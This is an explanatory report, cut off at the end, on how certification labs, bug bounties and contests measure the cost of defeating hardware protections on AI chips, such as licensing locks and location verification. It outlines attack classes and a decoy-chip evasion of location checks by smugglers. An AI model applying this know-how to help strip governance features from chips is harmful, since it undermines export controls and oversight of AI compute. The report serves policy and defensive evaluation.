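# Bug bounties and public hacking contests as comparative evidence of hardware security

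## What attack cost means and why it is hard to compare between chip makers

Hardware security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on a device's chip, its memory and the board around it. No chip withstands every attack, so engineers usually express a chip's security as an attack cost, meaning the money, time, skill and equipment needed to defeat a protection. Evidence about attack cost comes from laboratories that test products and issue certificates, and from outsiders who attack products for a reward. Both sources have become more important as governments consider rules for AI chips that restrict or report how they are used.

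A regulator may have to compare AI chips from two makers, each designed to run only while it holds a valid license from the regulator. Each maker claims that nobody could practically remove this restriction, and the regulator has to decide whether the two claims are equally good. One maker provides a laboratory certificate, and the other cites a public prize that nobody has won in two years. Even with this evidence, the regulator doesn't know what it would cost to unlock one chip of either design, let alone ten thousand.

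The example is invented, but US law may soon raise the same problem. As of November 2026, Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips, to its annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The clause sets no numerical standard for "reliable". Industry has not agreed that such verification is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association described the bill's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls NVIDIA's representatives telling him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,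 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### One-off cost and per-chip cost

Attack cost has two parts. The one-off cost, F, is what it takes to find and develop an attack the first time, including the dead ends. The per-chip cost, m, is what it takes to repeat the developed attack on each further chip. An attacker who unlocks n chips spends F + nm in total, so each unlocked chip costs

F/n + m

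Suppose an attack has a one-off cost F of $1,000,000 and an additional cost m of $500 for each chip unlocked. Over 10,000 chips, the one-off cost is $100 a chip, so each unlocked chip costs $600 in total. Over 10 chips, the same attack on the same hardware has a one-off cost of $100,000 a chip, so each costs $100,500, which is probably far more than the chip is worth.

Real attacks also divide into developing a technique and repeating it. Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) reports that Christopher Tarnovsky took six months to break into a trusted platform module, a small chip that guards a computer's keys. He estimated that the reverse-engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially. Once he had worked out the technique, getting the data from another such chip took six or seven hours.

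Now give the second maker's chip a one-off cost of $100,000 and a per-chip cost of $5,000.

| Chips unlocked | First maker (F = $1,000,000, m = $500) | Second maker (F = $100,000, m = $5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,500 | $105,000 |
| 10 | $100,500 | $15,000 |
| 200 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| 10,000 | $600 | $5,010 |

The first maker's product is much stronger against an attacker who wants ten chips, but much weaker against one who wants ten thousand. The ranking flips at 200 chips, so the regulator can't say which chip is more secure without specifying how many the attacker wants.

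That number depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that stealing sensitive data might require compromising only one device, while getting around a licensing restriction might mean modifying thousands or millions. One reported case of AI chip smuggling involved 2,400 chips, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the first maker's prices, an attack costs about $917 per chip when spread over 2,400 chips and about $502 per chip when spread over 450,000. The second figure assumes that all the smugglers share one attack or buy it from whoever developed it. If each ring has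 to develop its own attack, each pays F again.

A large one-off attack cost can therefore sound more reassuring than it should. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a study of smart-card chips, reports that a certification authority can class a chip as extremely secure if the only attack that works costs hundreds of millions of euros. That is sensible for one bank card, but €200 million spread over 450,000 AI chips is about €444 a chip, which a determined buyer might well pay. For a restriction that must hold across a whole fleet, the cost per chip usually matters more.

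Per-chip cost also includes the chips that the attacker ruins, which are easy to leave out. Suppose each attempt costs $500 in labor and machine time, and one attempt in ten fails and destroys a chip worth $30,000. Ten attempts then cost $5,000 in work and $30,000 in hardware and yield nine unlocked chips, so m is about $3,900. If only half the attempts succeed, m is $31,000. When chips are this expensive, the failure rate can matter more than everything else in m combined. Petrie and Aarne list the success rate of the modification, along with equipment, time and cost, among the factors that decide whether a physical attack scales.

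### Why both numbers need the same yardstick

Suppose the first maker reports a cost of $600 per unlocked chip. The regulator can compare that figure with the second maker's only if both makers calculated cost on the same basis. They may have assumed different values of n. One may have included the full purchase price of a specialized microscope, and the other only three days' rental. One may have counted the months spent on failed ideas, and the other only the attempt that worked.

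The cost of an attack depends just as much on who carries it out. In a conference talk, the test laboratory Brightsight (2011) listed what a laboratory has and an ordinary attacker lacks: the developer's design information, the source code, racks of equipment and 35 fellow experts. Such a laboratory's cost figure applies to an attacker who has the design information. Outsiders who work without it will tend to arrive at a higher figure, even for the same chip. A difference between two makers' figures may therefore only reflect a difference between their testers.

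The figures also go out of date. Once someone publishes a technique, the next attacker only has to reproduce it, which may take a few weeks instead of six months. Cost also depends on the attacker. A state that already employs chip engineers and owns the microscopes spends much less extra than a smuggling ring that has to hire engineers and rent microscopes. A comparison therefore has to assume the same attacker, number of chips, starting knowledge and date for each chip.

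### Kinds of attack, from software to silicon

Hardware attacks differ in how far into the device the attacker has to go, and this decides much of the equipment bill.

Attacks on software-reachable flaws are the least intrusive. These flaws are mistakes in a chip's firmware (the low-level code that runs on the chip itself) or in the software around it, and exploiting one may take no more than a computer. Finding one can take skilled people a long time, so F may be high, but m is close to zero because the attacker runs the same code on every chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that companies trying to evade domestic rules might look for such flaws or buy information about them, since using one leaves room for plausible deniability. Makers can often fix these flaws with an update, but an owner who benefits from a flaw has little reason to install it, which is one argument for licensing schemes that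 force updates.

Fault injection means disturbing a chip with a voltage, electromagnetic or laser pulse so that it makes an error useful to the attacker, such as accepting a signature it should reject. The most common techniques in *SoK* (2025), a beginner's review of the field, are voltage glitching, clock glitching (upsetting the chip's timing signal), lasers and electromagnetic pulses. Breier and Hou, in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, class voltage and clock glitching as low-cost, and fault injection devices often sell for less than $1,000. Repeating an attack on many chips can also be inexpensive. In one case from Brightsight's talk, voltage glitching unblocked more than 300,000 chips on a production line with a 100 percent success rate, and the laboratory rated the attack "basic". Those chips were simpler than a modern AI accelerator, so the case shows that a physical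 attack can scale, but not whether one would scale to AI accelerators.

A side-channel attack recovers a secret from a chip's power use, emissions or timing. The attacker needs measuring equipment, such as an oscilloscope, and the expertise to interpret its readings, but can often leave the chip undamaged. The cost of attacking each additional chip depends on whether the chips share a key. Extracting a shared key once unlocks all of them, but if each chip has its own key, the attacker has to repeat the measurements every time.

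Some attackers target the wiring around the chip instead. Researchers at KU Leuven built a module for less than 50 euros that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract sensitive information from protected cloud servers. A similar attack, TEE.fail, takes three minutes once the attacker also controls the operating system, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog. It defeats the protected computing modes of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Both attacks have a very low m, though neither the price nor the time includes the research that came first.

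The most intrusive attacks open the chip. *Tamper resistance and hardware security*, a 2008 University of Cambridge lecture, divides these into semi-invasive attacks, in which the attacker removes the packaging but leaves the circuit intact, and invasive attacks, in which the attacker works on the circuit itself. Laser fault injection is usually semi-invasive, a type of attack the lecture describes as inexpensive and easy to repeat. Invasive attacks normally need costly equipment, experts and time. Tarnovsky's attack was invasive and relied on a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits at a microscopic scale.

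Chip designers can raise m. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip, each of which checks for a license and stops some essential piece of work without one. An attacker with an ion beam would have to make thousands of precise edits on every chip without breaking the nearby logic. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the area of an NVIDIA H100. The blocks store no secret for a side-channel attack to extract. This argument is about a design on paper, however, and a flaw shared by all the blocks could bring m back down.

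### Governance features and the owner-attacker

A governance feature is a function in or around an AI chip that restricts or reports its use. Location verification is the one closest to deployment. In its usual form, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. Usage licensing makes a chip slow down or stop when its license runs out. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about its identity and the software it runs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes NVIDIA's version, which combines an identity fused into the hardware with signed measurements of the firmware and configuration. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to run Fleet Intelligence,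 its free tool for checking the location and identity of its products, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

The owner of a chip with governance features often has a reason to break them, whereas in most computer security the owner wants the protections to work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, partly because covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, mentions the more ordinary motives of hiding smuggling and avoiding a remote shutdown by regulators. An attacker who lawfully or physically holds the chip can work on it directly for as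 long as needed and can buy spares to practice on.

Petrie and Aarne separate covert owner-attackers, who need to avoid detection, from overt ones, who don't. A company hiding from its own government can involve only a few trusted employees and has to explain any chips that go missing before an inspection. A state that openly abandons a treaty might assign thousands of specialists to the attack. A covert attacker's cost includes the risk of getting caught, so inspections can raise that cost without any change to the chip.

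Current methods of verifying a chip's location identify the chip by cryptographic keys stored inside it, according to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). A smuggler who extracts the keys could leave a decoy in the approved data center to answer the server's signals and ship the real chip elsewhere. NVIDIA's Confidential Compute, the protected mode that supplies the attestation, was not built to resist advanced physical attacks. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In a test on 24 NVIDIA H200s, their method identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time from one reading and every time from the better of two. Nobody tried to fake a chip in that test, and the cost of doing so is unknown. Tee and Happel expect that it would take several rounds of deliberate attack to establish the method's security.

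CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that location verification is meant to help partly by forcing smugglers to spend money on getting around it. That amount is the attack cost, and somebody has to measure it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report that Feldgoise co-wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found such a system feasible but with significant shortcomings.

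### Ways to measure it

Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, licensed laboratories evaluate a product against a stated claim and give each attack a points score, called its attack potential. In a bug bounty, a vendor makes a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The vendor sets the scope, which may exclude attacks by the device's owner. In a timed contest such as Pwn2Own, researchers prepare attacks beforehand and demonstrate them on stage. In a research device program, a vendor lends outsiders a product with some protections relaxed so that they can study the rest. A public chip challenge offers a prize for achieving one defined goal on one chip design, such as reading out a hidden secret.

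## How certification laboratories rate the cost of an attack

Common Criteria comes closest to a common standard for measuring the cost of an attack. The United States and its allies drew it up in the mid-1990s to replace their separate national schemes, and makers of smartcards, trusted platform modules and electronic signature devices still rely on it. The vendor pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate a product. A certification body, usually a public agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. A 2024 regulation created the European Union's own version, the EUCC.

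### From the vendor's claim to the certificate

The vendor begins by writing a security target, a document that names the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions the vendor assumes. Security targets for chips usually follow a protection profile, a template for a whole class of products. Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of a widely used security engineering textbook, gives examples of a threat, an attacker who causes errors while data is loading, and of an assumption, that the people who manage the device do so securely. An attack that depends on breaking an assumption doesn't count against the product. Industry writes some protection profiles itself. Eurosmart, the industry's trade association, issued the latest one for security chips, and Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales sponsored it, according to Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026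 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026).

The vendor also chooses how demanding the evaluation will be. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, describes the rigor of the whole examination, including the paperwork. A separate five-step scale, AVA_VAN, covers the search for weaknesses. It matters more for attack cost because each step requires resistance to attackers at least as strong as those at the step below. The EU scheme's founding regulation, on EUR-Lex, also ties its assurance levels to AVA_VAN. At AVA_VAN.5, the top step, a chip must withstand attackers with "high" attack potential. BSI (2026), for example, certified an Infineon security chip at EAL6 with AVA_VAN.5 after an evaluation by the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik.

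The laboratory may receive specially prepared chips along with the source code and design information. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes these chips in detail. On an "open sample", evaluators can run their own test software and switch off some of the firmware's protections. A "sample with known secrets" holds a key that the evaluators already know, so they can tell at once whether an attack has recovered the right one. These chips save a lot of time. For example, a fault injection attack with light needs the right beam position, energy and timing, among other settings, and the product may disable itself when it detects an attempt. With an open sample, evaluators can look for weak spots safely before attacking the real product.

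ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, in addition to the analysis on paper. If a card maker builds a product on a certified chip, the laboratory reuses the chip's results and spends one to three person-months on the combination. Evaluators have to consider a standard catalog of attacks, including physical changes to the circuit, fault injection, side-channel attacks, attacks on random number generation and misuse of leftover test functions, but they need to carry out only those agreed with the certification body.

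The evaluators calculate a score for each attack path they find. If partial results already prove that an attack would succeed, they can stop early and estimate the remaining time. The vendor may dispute the score, but the certification body makes the final decision. If every attack path scores high enough for the claimed level, the product can receive its certificate, which is typically valid for several years. A certificate that BSI (2025) issued for a family of Infineon chips is valid until February 2030.

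### The attack potential table

Smartcard evaluators use their own version of the Common Criteria scoring table. In slides on its origins, the French laboratory CESTI LETI explains that the industry wanted comparable results from different evaluations. The laboratory also notes that powerful attacks on cards are "not necessarily 'costly'". ENISA lists version 2 of the table as applicable since December 16, 2025.

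Evaluators score an attack twice, once for "identification" (finding the attack and showing that it works) and once for "exploitation" (repeating it on another copy of the product). The two scores correspond roughly to the one-off cost F and the per-chip cost m. The scoring assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack, using a step-by-step script from whoever found it.

| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
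|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 7 (experts in several fields) | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) to 9 (known to a few individuals) | 0 to 5 |
| Number of sample chips | 0 (under 10) to 3 (over 100) | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | 0 (none) to 7 (several bespoke machines) | 0 to 8 |
| Specially prepared samples | 0 (public or not needed) to 9 (never leave the developer) | Not scored |

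The equipment rating depends mainly on purchase price. A tool costing up to €10,000 is "standard", one between €10,000 and €200,000 is "specialized", and a more expensive one is "bespoke". The points for design knowledge and specially prepared samples reflect how well the vendor protects both, so a chip can score better if the vendor keeps its design documents in a more secure building.

The evaluators add up the points for each attack path, and one weak path is enough to fail a product. A total of 31 or more means the product resists attackers with high attack potential on that path. Totals of 25 to 30 count as moderate, 21 to 24 as enhanced-basic and 16 to 20 as basic, and a total of 15 or less earns no rating.

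Evaluators can also mark a factor as "not practical", which automatically puts that attack path in the high band. Whether this rating is fair depends on how the product works. In one of ENISA's examples, each card holds only its own keys and the operator deactivates a lost card within days, so an attack that takes a week is useless. But an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile if every card holds the same system-wide keys.

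### Scoring a real attack

EUCLEAK is an attack on security chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips. Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab demonstrated it in *EUCLEAK* (2024) on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small USB device that people use to sign in to websites. The device proves its identity with a secret key inside an Infineon chip. The duration of one step in the chip's signature calculation varied, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed enough of this variation to work out the secret key and clone the device.

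Roche gives most of the details that an evaluator would need. The project ran for two years with long pauses. Roche learned how Infineon's code worked by measuring an openly sold programmable smartcard that had a similar chip and let Roche set the keys. The measuring equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but thinks the cheaper one would have been enough. Repeating the attack takes a few minutes of measurements on the opened device and about 24 hours of analysis.

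The score below is an unofficial estimate from these facts. A laboratory might choose differently on several rows.

| Factor | Finding | Repeating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 | More than a month to find; slightly over a day to repeat |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | A new attack needs an expert; a script needs a proficient user |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | No confidential documents |
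| Number of sample chips | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | Specialized tools for measuring emissions |
| Specially prepared samples | 0 | – | The practice card was on public sale |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 23 overall |

A total of 23 is in the enhanced-basic band, two below the high band that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Some rows could be scored differently, but not by enough for the product to pass. If the evaluators treat all the equipment as standard because each piece is cheap, and accept Roche's estimate that better software would cut the analysis to under an hour, the total falls to 18. The scoring most favorable to the product counts Roche as an expert in several fields, requires an expert to repeat the attack as well, adds the exceptional extra point for work over four months, and adds two points because nobody knew that the practice card could stand in for the real one. That total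 is 30, one point short of the high band.

### What one total hides

The smartcard industry scores the difficulty of finding an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it, because users of certificates need to know both. But the final score adds them together, so two attacks can get the same total even if one is much easier to repeat than the other.

In one hypothetical design, every chip in the production run shares one master key. Extracting it takes more than a month (5 points), experts in several fields (7), sensitive design documents (4), between 30 and 99 sample chips (2) and several bespoke machines (7), for a total of 25 points. ENISA awards no points for repeating the attack when the first attack exposes a master key common to all copies. A second design gives each chip its own key. Finding an attack on it takes one expert a few weeks with specialized equipment (11 points),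 and each repetition takes an expert up to a month with the same equipment (14), so the total is also 25.

A regulator who wants to keep 10,000 AI chips under license should strongly prefer the second design. With the master key, an attacker who has unlocked one chip can unlock the rest with almost no extra work. Against the second design, even one week of expert work per chip adds up to about 190 years of labor. The two subtotals would show this difference, but the regulator would have to ask for them, because the EU requires public certification reports to include the AVA_VAN level and an outline of the testing, but not the points for individual attacks.

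The scale is also coarse at the top. Once every attack path reaches 31 points, the table doesn't distinguish a chip that barely passes from one that a state laboratory would need a decade to break. A machine that costs €250,000 gets the same points as one that costs €5 million. If two chips have certificates at the same level, a buyer therefore knows that both met the same threshold, but not which is harder to attack.

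Some of the point values in the smartcard table make sense only for cheap chips. Needing 99 samples to find an attack adds just 2 points to the score. That seems reasonable for smartcards, but 99 AI chips at $30,000 each cost about $3 million, so the table would probably understate the cost of an attack that uses up many AI chips.

### Why a regulator might still want certificates

Even with these limits, a laboratory evaluation produces a result for a product that doesn't interest hackers, which contests and bounties can't be relied on to do. If nobody enters a contest or reports a flaw to a vendor's bounty, the buyer can't tell whether the product is strong or merely uninteresting. A laboratory spends its three person-months either way, and ENISA expects it to justify any departure from that figure to the certification body.

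Physical attacks are the core of the laboratories' work, and the assumed attacker resembles an AI chip owner who attacks their own chip. In ENISA's scoring, the attacker has bought the product or obtained it some other way, and has no time limit for analyzing or modifying it. A vendor's own bounty may exclude this kind of attacker.

Full design access also lets evaluators go straight to the part they suspect, whereas outsiders may spend most of their time learning how a chip works and give up before they reach the weak part. The rules require evaluators to rate the entire attack as an outsider would experience it, which, at least on paper, keeps the score from applying only to an insider. When evaluators use special samples, they calculate the score once for an attacker without such samples and once for an attacker who obtained them, adding points for how well the vendor guards them. In most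 cases the lower total counts. Rating attacks this way makes the score more useful for comparing two makers than the raw time each laboratory spent.

### Who pays, and who picks the laboratory

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, is the scheme's best-known critic. He traces its central problem to a European predecessor of Common Criteria that made the vendor arrange the evaluation, instead of the government that would rely on the product. Vendors began to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. In theory a laboratory that cut corners could lose its license, but Anderson says none ever did.

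Rigor also varies by country. Anderson describes evaluation as almost impossibly difficult in Germany, somewhere in the middle in the Netherlands, and easy on vendors in Spain and Hungary. An evaluation in Germany may cost three times as much as one in Hungary. Officials can't discuss these differences openly without a diplomatic incident, so nobody fixes them. These are one expert's judgments from 2020, not measurements, but they cast serious doubt on whether certificates are comparable, since two chips could both pass AVA_VAN.5 after quite different amounts of scrutiny. Outside Europe, most countries that take part in the scheme don't have to accept the high levels. According to the 2026 Infineon certificate, international recognition extends only to components up to EAL2.

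Making the buyer responsible also causes problems. Under the Orange Book, a US scheme that ran from 1985 to 2000, the National Security Agency evaluated products that government users wanted, at public expense. Evaluations could take two or three years, and Anderson says the products were always obsolete by then. A regulator of AI chips could try something in between, such as paying a laboratory it chooses and perhaps also offering a public prize.

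Laboratories also have limited time. ENISA says evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so they can miss a flaw that takes a researcher a year to find. Evaluators can extrapolate from partial results, but only for attacks they have already thought of.

The most important limit of certification for governance features may be its scope. The certificate covers the claim in the vendor's security target, and Anderson reports that vendors write protection profiles around what they can do easily. They might submit the code that starts the device and leave out most of the operating system. An AI chip maker could certify the small block that stores the chip's identity key and leave out the firmware that slows the chip when its license expires. The certificate would be accurate, but the regulator wouldn't know how hard it is to remove the restriction.

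The EU scheme's hardware rules make this outcome fairly likely. At the top two AVA_VAN steps, they cover "smart cards and similar devices" and "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals. A whole AI accelerator doesn't obviously fit either group. The closest match looks like a profile the EU recommends for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip.

Certification could also keep AI chip makers out for reasons unrelated to security. Anderson says a startup may need several million euros and several years to get secure cryptographic hardware certified. AVA_VAN.5 in effect requires developers to work on systems cut off from the internet. Anderson thinks smartcard companies pushed for this partly to keep makers of competing products, including the protected computing modes in ordinary processors, out of their markets.

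### Evaluated products that outsiders broke

In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson at Cambridge examined two widely used payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They found that someone with basic technical skills could tap the connection between the card and the terminal and record card details and PINs, using tools about as simple as a paper clip, a needle and a small recorder. The terminals' internal protections mostly worked as designed but didn't cover that connection.

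The payment company Visa claimed that the terminals had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. When the researchers asked GCHQ, the British intelligence agency responsible for the UK scheme, it replied that nobody had registered the evaluation with it. The vendors had called the terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", so GCHQ didn't consider them its responsibility. The terminals therefore had no certificate level to compare, and the episode is better evidence of how loosely vendors could use the Common Criteria name than of how laboratories perform under a certification body's supervision. Buyers can avoid this problem by checking that a certificate appears in the official register.

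In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Matus Nemec and colleagues, described ROCA, a flaw in properly certified products. An Infineon software library generated the secret numbers behind RSA keys in a predictable way, so an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one. Identity cards and trusted platform modules, some certified at EAL5+, used the library. The flaw had gone unnoticed since 2012 or earlier.

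The ROCA attack needed only rented computers, with no laboratory equipment or contact with the chip. At 2017 prices, the researchers estimated that it would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. Each key had to be attacked separately, so these are costs per chip. It was therefore cheap to attack thousands of devices with short keys and rather expensive to attack those with longer ones. Knowing that two products are both vulnerable to ROCA is not enough to tell which is weaker.

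EUCLEAK went undetected for much longer. Roche estimates that Infineon's chips had the flaw for more than 14 years, during which the chips and the faulty part of the library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Lax laboratories in lenient countries can't be the whole explanation, because the certificates that Roche lists for the chip family in the YubiKey all came from BSI, in the country that Anderson calls the hardest. Evaluators could read the source code, and Roche was surprised to find that the running time of such a sensitive step varied. Dozens of evaluations may add less assurance than they seem to if each starts from the same list of attacks and relies on earlier results.

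The risk to a YubiKey's owner is modest because a thief has to take the device, open it and return it unnoticed. Roche recommends continuing to use the product. An attacker who owns the device doesn't have to steal it or hide the tampering. If an AI chip kept its identity key in a part with a similar flaw, the chip's owner could take as long as needed to copy the key.

Many German identity documents contain Infineon chips. After EUCLEAK, BSI told reporters that none of these documents was vulnerable, because they don't use Infineon's own cryptographic library, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. BSI also issued three new certificates for trusted platform modules with corrected software and said it was still analysing other products, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports. A BSI spokesperson added that some products can be updated, while others may need to be handled through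 risk management, which leaves the chips already in use unchanged.

### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

Three cases can't show how often certificates fail. The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic has tried to measure this. In *sec-certs* (2024), Adam Janovsky and colleagues used software to read tens of thousands of certification documents and match the products to publicly reported vulnerabilities. They found that certain security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities.

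This is the best available evidence that some parts of certification track real security, but it's a correlation. Vendors that choose demanding requirements may also be more careful. The products differ in complexity too. Anderson counted only 85 of 1,472 certified products at EAL6 or above in 2020, and many of the products at high levels are smartcards and similar chips, which do very little compared with an operating system or a network router. The number of reported flaws also depends on who is looking for them. Before September 2024, a count of reported flaws would have missed the one behind EUCLEAK in every product that contained it.

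Another study by the same group, *Chain of Trust* (2024), mapped how certified products refer to each other. It found that about a dozen certified components support at least a tenth of all the products in the scheme. A flaw in one popular component can therefore undermine many certificates at once, as happened with Infineon's library. Two AI chips from different makers might contain the same licensed security block, and their certificates would then rest largely on the same evidence.

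### What the EU scheme changed in 2025 and 2026

A certificate describes one version of a product in one configuration at one time, but buyers often read more into it, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which took effect at the end of December 2025, addresses this problem in the EU scheme by spelling out what happens when new threats lead to a reassessment of an unchanged product. If the product fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. A change that fixes an exploitable flaw now normally counts as a major change and requires a new evaluation, which protects buyers from careless patches but could also make vendors slower to issue them.

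The regulation also makes it easier to see what a certificate covers. ENISA now has to publish the security target for every certificate. Eurosmart (2025) had asked that only sanitized versions become public, and the rules do let vendors remove sensitive parts. The certification report should describe relevant threats that the evaluated functions don't counter, along with the approach and depth of the testing. The list of uncountered threats could be the most useful part for a regulator. If a chip's evaluation left out physical attacks by the owner, the certificate provides no evidence about the chip's security against smugglers.

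Comparisons over time remain difficult. New versions of the scoring documents apply only to evaluations that start after they take effect, partly so that vendors don't have to redo work halfway through. Two chips certified in the same month may have passed under different versions of the table, so a regulator comparing them needs to know when each evaluation began.

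## What bug bounty prices and payments reveal

In a bug bounty, the vendor publishes a list of attacks and prices, outsiders decide whether to try, and the vendor pays only those who succeed. Unlike a laboratory evaluation, a bounty therefore guarantees no minimum effort. It is also hard to infer the cost of an attack from prices and payments, because vendors set prices for several reasons and keep private most of what an outsider would need to interpret a payment.

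Apple is a useful main case because it designs its own chips and publishes detailed rules. Its bounty program began in 2016 as invitation-only and paid at most $200,000, but Apple later opened it to everyone and raised the maximum to about $1 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple opens security bug bounty to all researchers*. Apple (2025) reports paying over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. The typical researcher probably received much less, because several individual reports earned $500,000.

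### From report to payment

To earn a bounty under Apple's guidelines, a flaw must affect the latest public version of an Apple product in a standard configuration. The researcher sends an explanation and a reliable way to reproduce the problem. The top rewards also require a working exploit, a program that carries out the attack. Apple's engineers then reproduce the attack and judge its impact, a stage called triage, and check whether someone else reported the flaw first. Apple fixes the flaw, credits the researcher in a public advisory and normally decides on payment only after the fix. Researchers who publish before the advisory lose the reward.

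| Step | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|
| Scope and prices | Everything, though the vendor can change both |
| Report | Nothing, or a yearly total |
| Triage | Nothing |
| Duplicate check | Nothing; the researcher learns only the result |
| Fix | A short advisory, often with the researcher's name |
| Payment | Yearly totals, plus whatever researchers announce |

The duplicate check can cause bitter arguments. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects posts by Mysk, a security research team that reported a macOS flaw to Apple in October 2025. Five months later Apple told the team that the report was a duplicate and paid nothing. Mysk doubts that it was a duplicate but cannot check, and says it will stop submitting to the program. Another researcher in the collection, whom Apple eventually paid, blamed disorganization rather than bad faith.

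Even when vendors identify duplicate reports honestly, buyers miss useful evidence. Google's rules for Android and its own devices treat a report as a duplicate if it shares a fix with a problem Google already knew about, including one its own staff found. When several people find the same flaw independently, it probably wasn't very hard to find. Buyers could use the number of duplicates to help judge how hard a product is to attack, but vendors' yearly summaries tend to leave it out.

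Google's program for Chrome is more open than most. According to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, most reports become public 14 weeks after the fix. Outsiders can then read how the attack worked, though they don't know how many others tried and failed.

### Apple's price list

In October 2025 Apple announced higher maximum rewards for five kinds of attack, which took effect that November.

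| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the user ("zero-click") | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Remote, with one click by the user | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| By radio from close by | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Physical access to a locked device | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| From a malicious app to control of the system | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Bonuses can bring the top reward above $5 million.

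Apple gives two reasons for the increases. One is that newer protections, such as a defense against memory errors in the iPhone 17, make exploits harder and slower to develop. The other is that it wants prices to match real threats. The only system-level attacks it sees on iPhones in practice come from mercenary spyware, which companies sell for use against a few chosen targets. Apple therefore raised prices most for remote attacks, and said it was lowering them for kinds of attack it rarely sees in practice. Outsiders can't tell how much of each increase reflects the difficulty of the attack and how much reflects the harm Apple wants to prevent.

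Rewards for Mac flaws fell instead. In December 2025 the Mac security researcher Csaba Fitzl noticed that the reward for fully bypassing TCC, the system that controls which apps can read private data, had dropped from $30,500 to $5,000. 9to5Mac's *Apple's baffling bug bounty changes finally make sense* (2026) connects the cut to AI tools, which are good at finding this kind of flaw. If that is right, the reward fell partly because these flaws became easier to find. Fitzl worried that even fewer researchers would study the Mac and that more of them would sell what they found.

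Apple's list also includes Private Cloud Compute, the company's server system for handling AI requests from its devices. The system relies on attestation to show what software it runs, which is close to a governance feature. Apple offers $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code there from a privileged position on the network, and $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code. Neither price is for an attack by an owner with physical access to the server.

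### Paying for a verified capability

Every bounty program has to define what counts as success, because a crash might be harmless or the first step of a takeover, and the researcher has an interest in claiming the more serious. Apple does this with Target Flags, an idea it took from capture-the-flag hacking competitions.

Each time a device starts, the operating system picks random numbers and stores them where any program can read them. The researcher's exploit must then make the program under attack, or the kernel (the core of the operating system), use one of these numbers in a specified way. Apple recognizes three levels of control:

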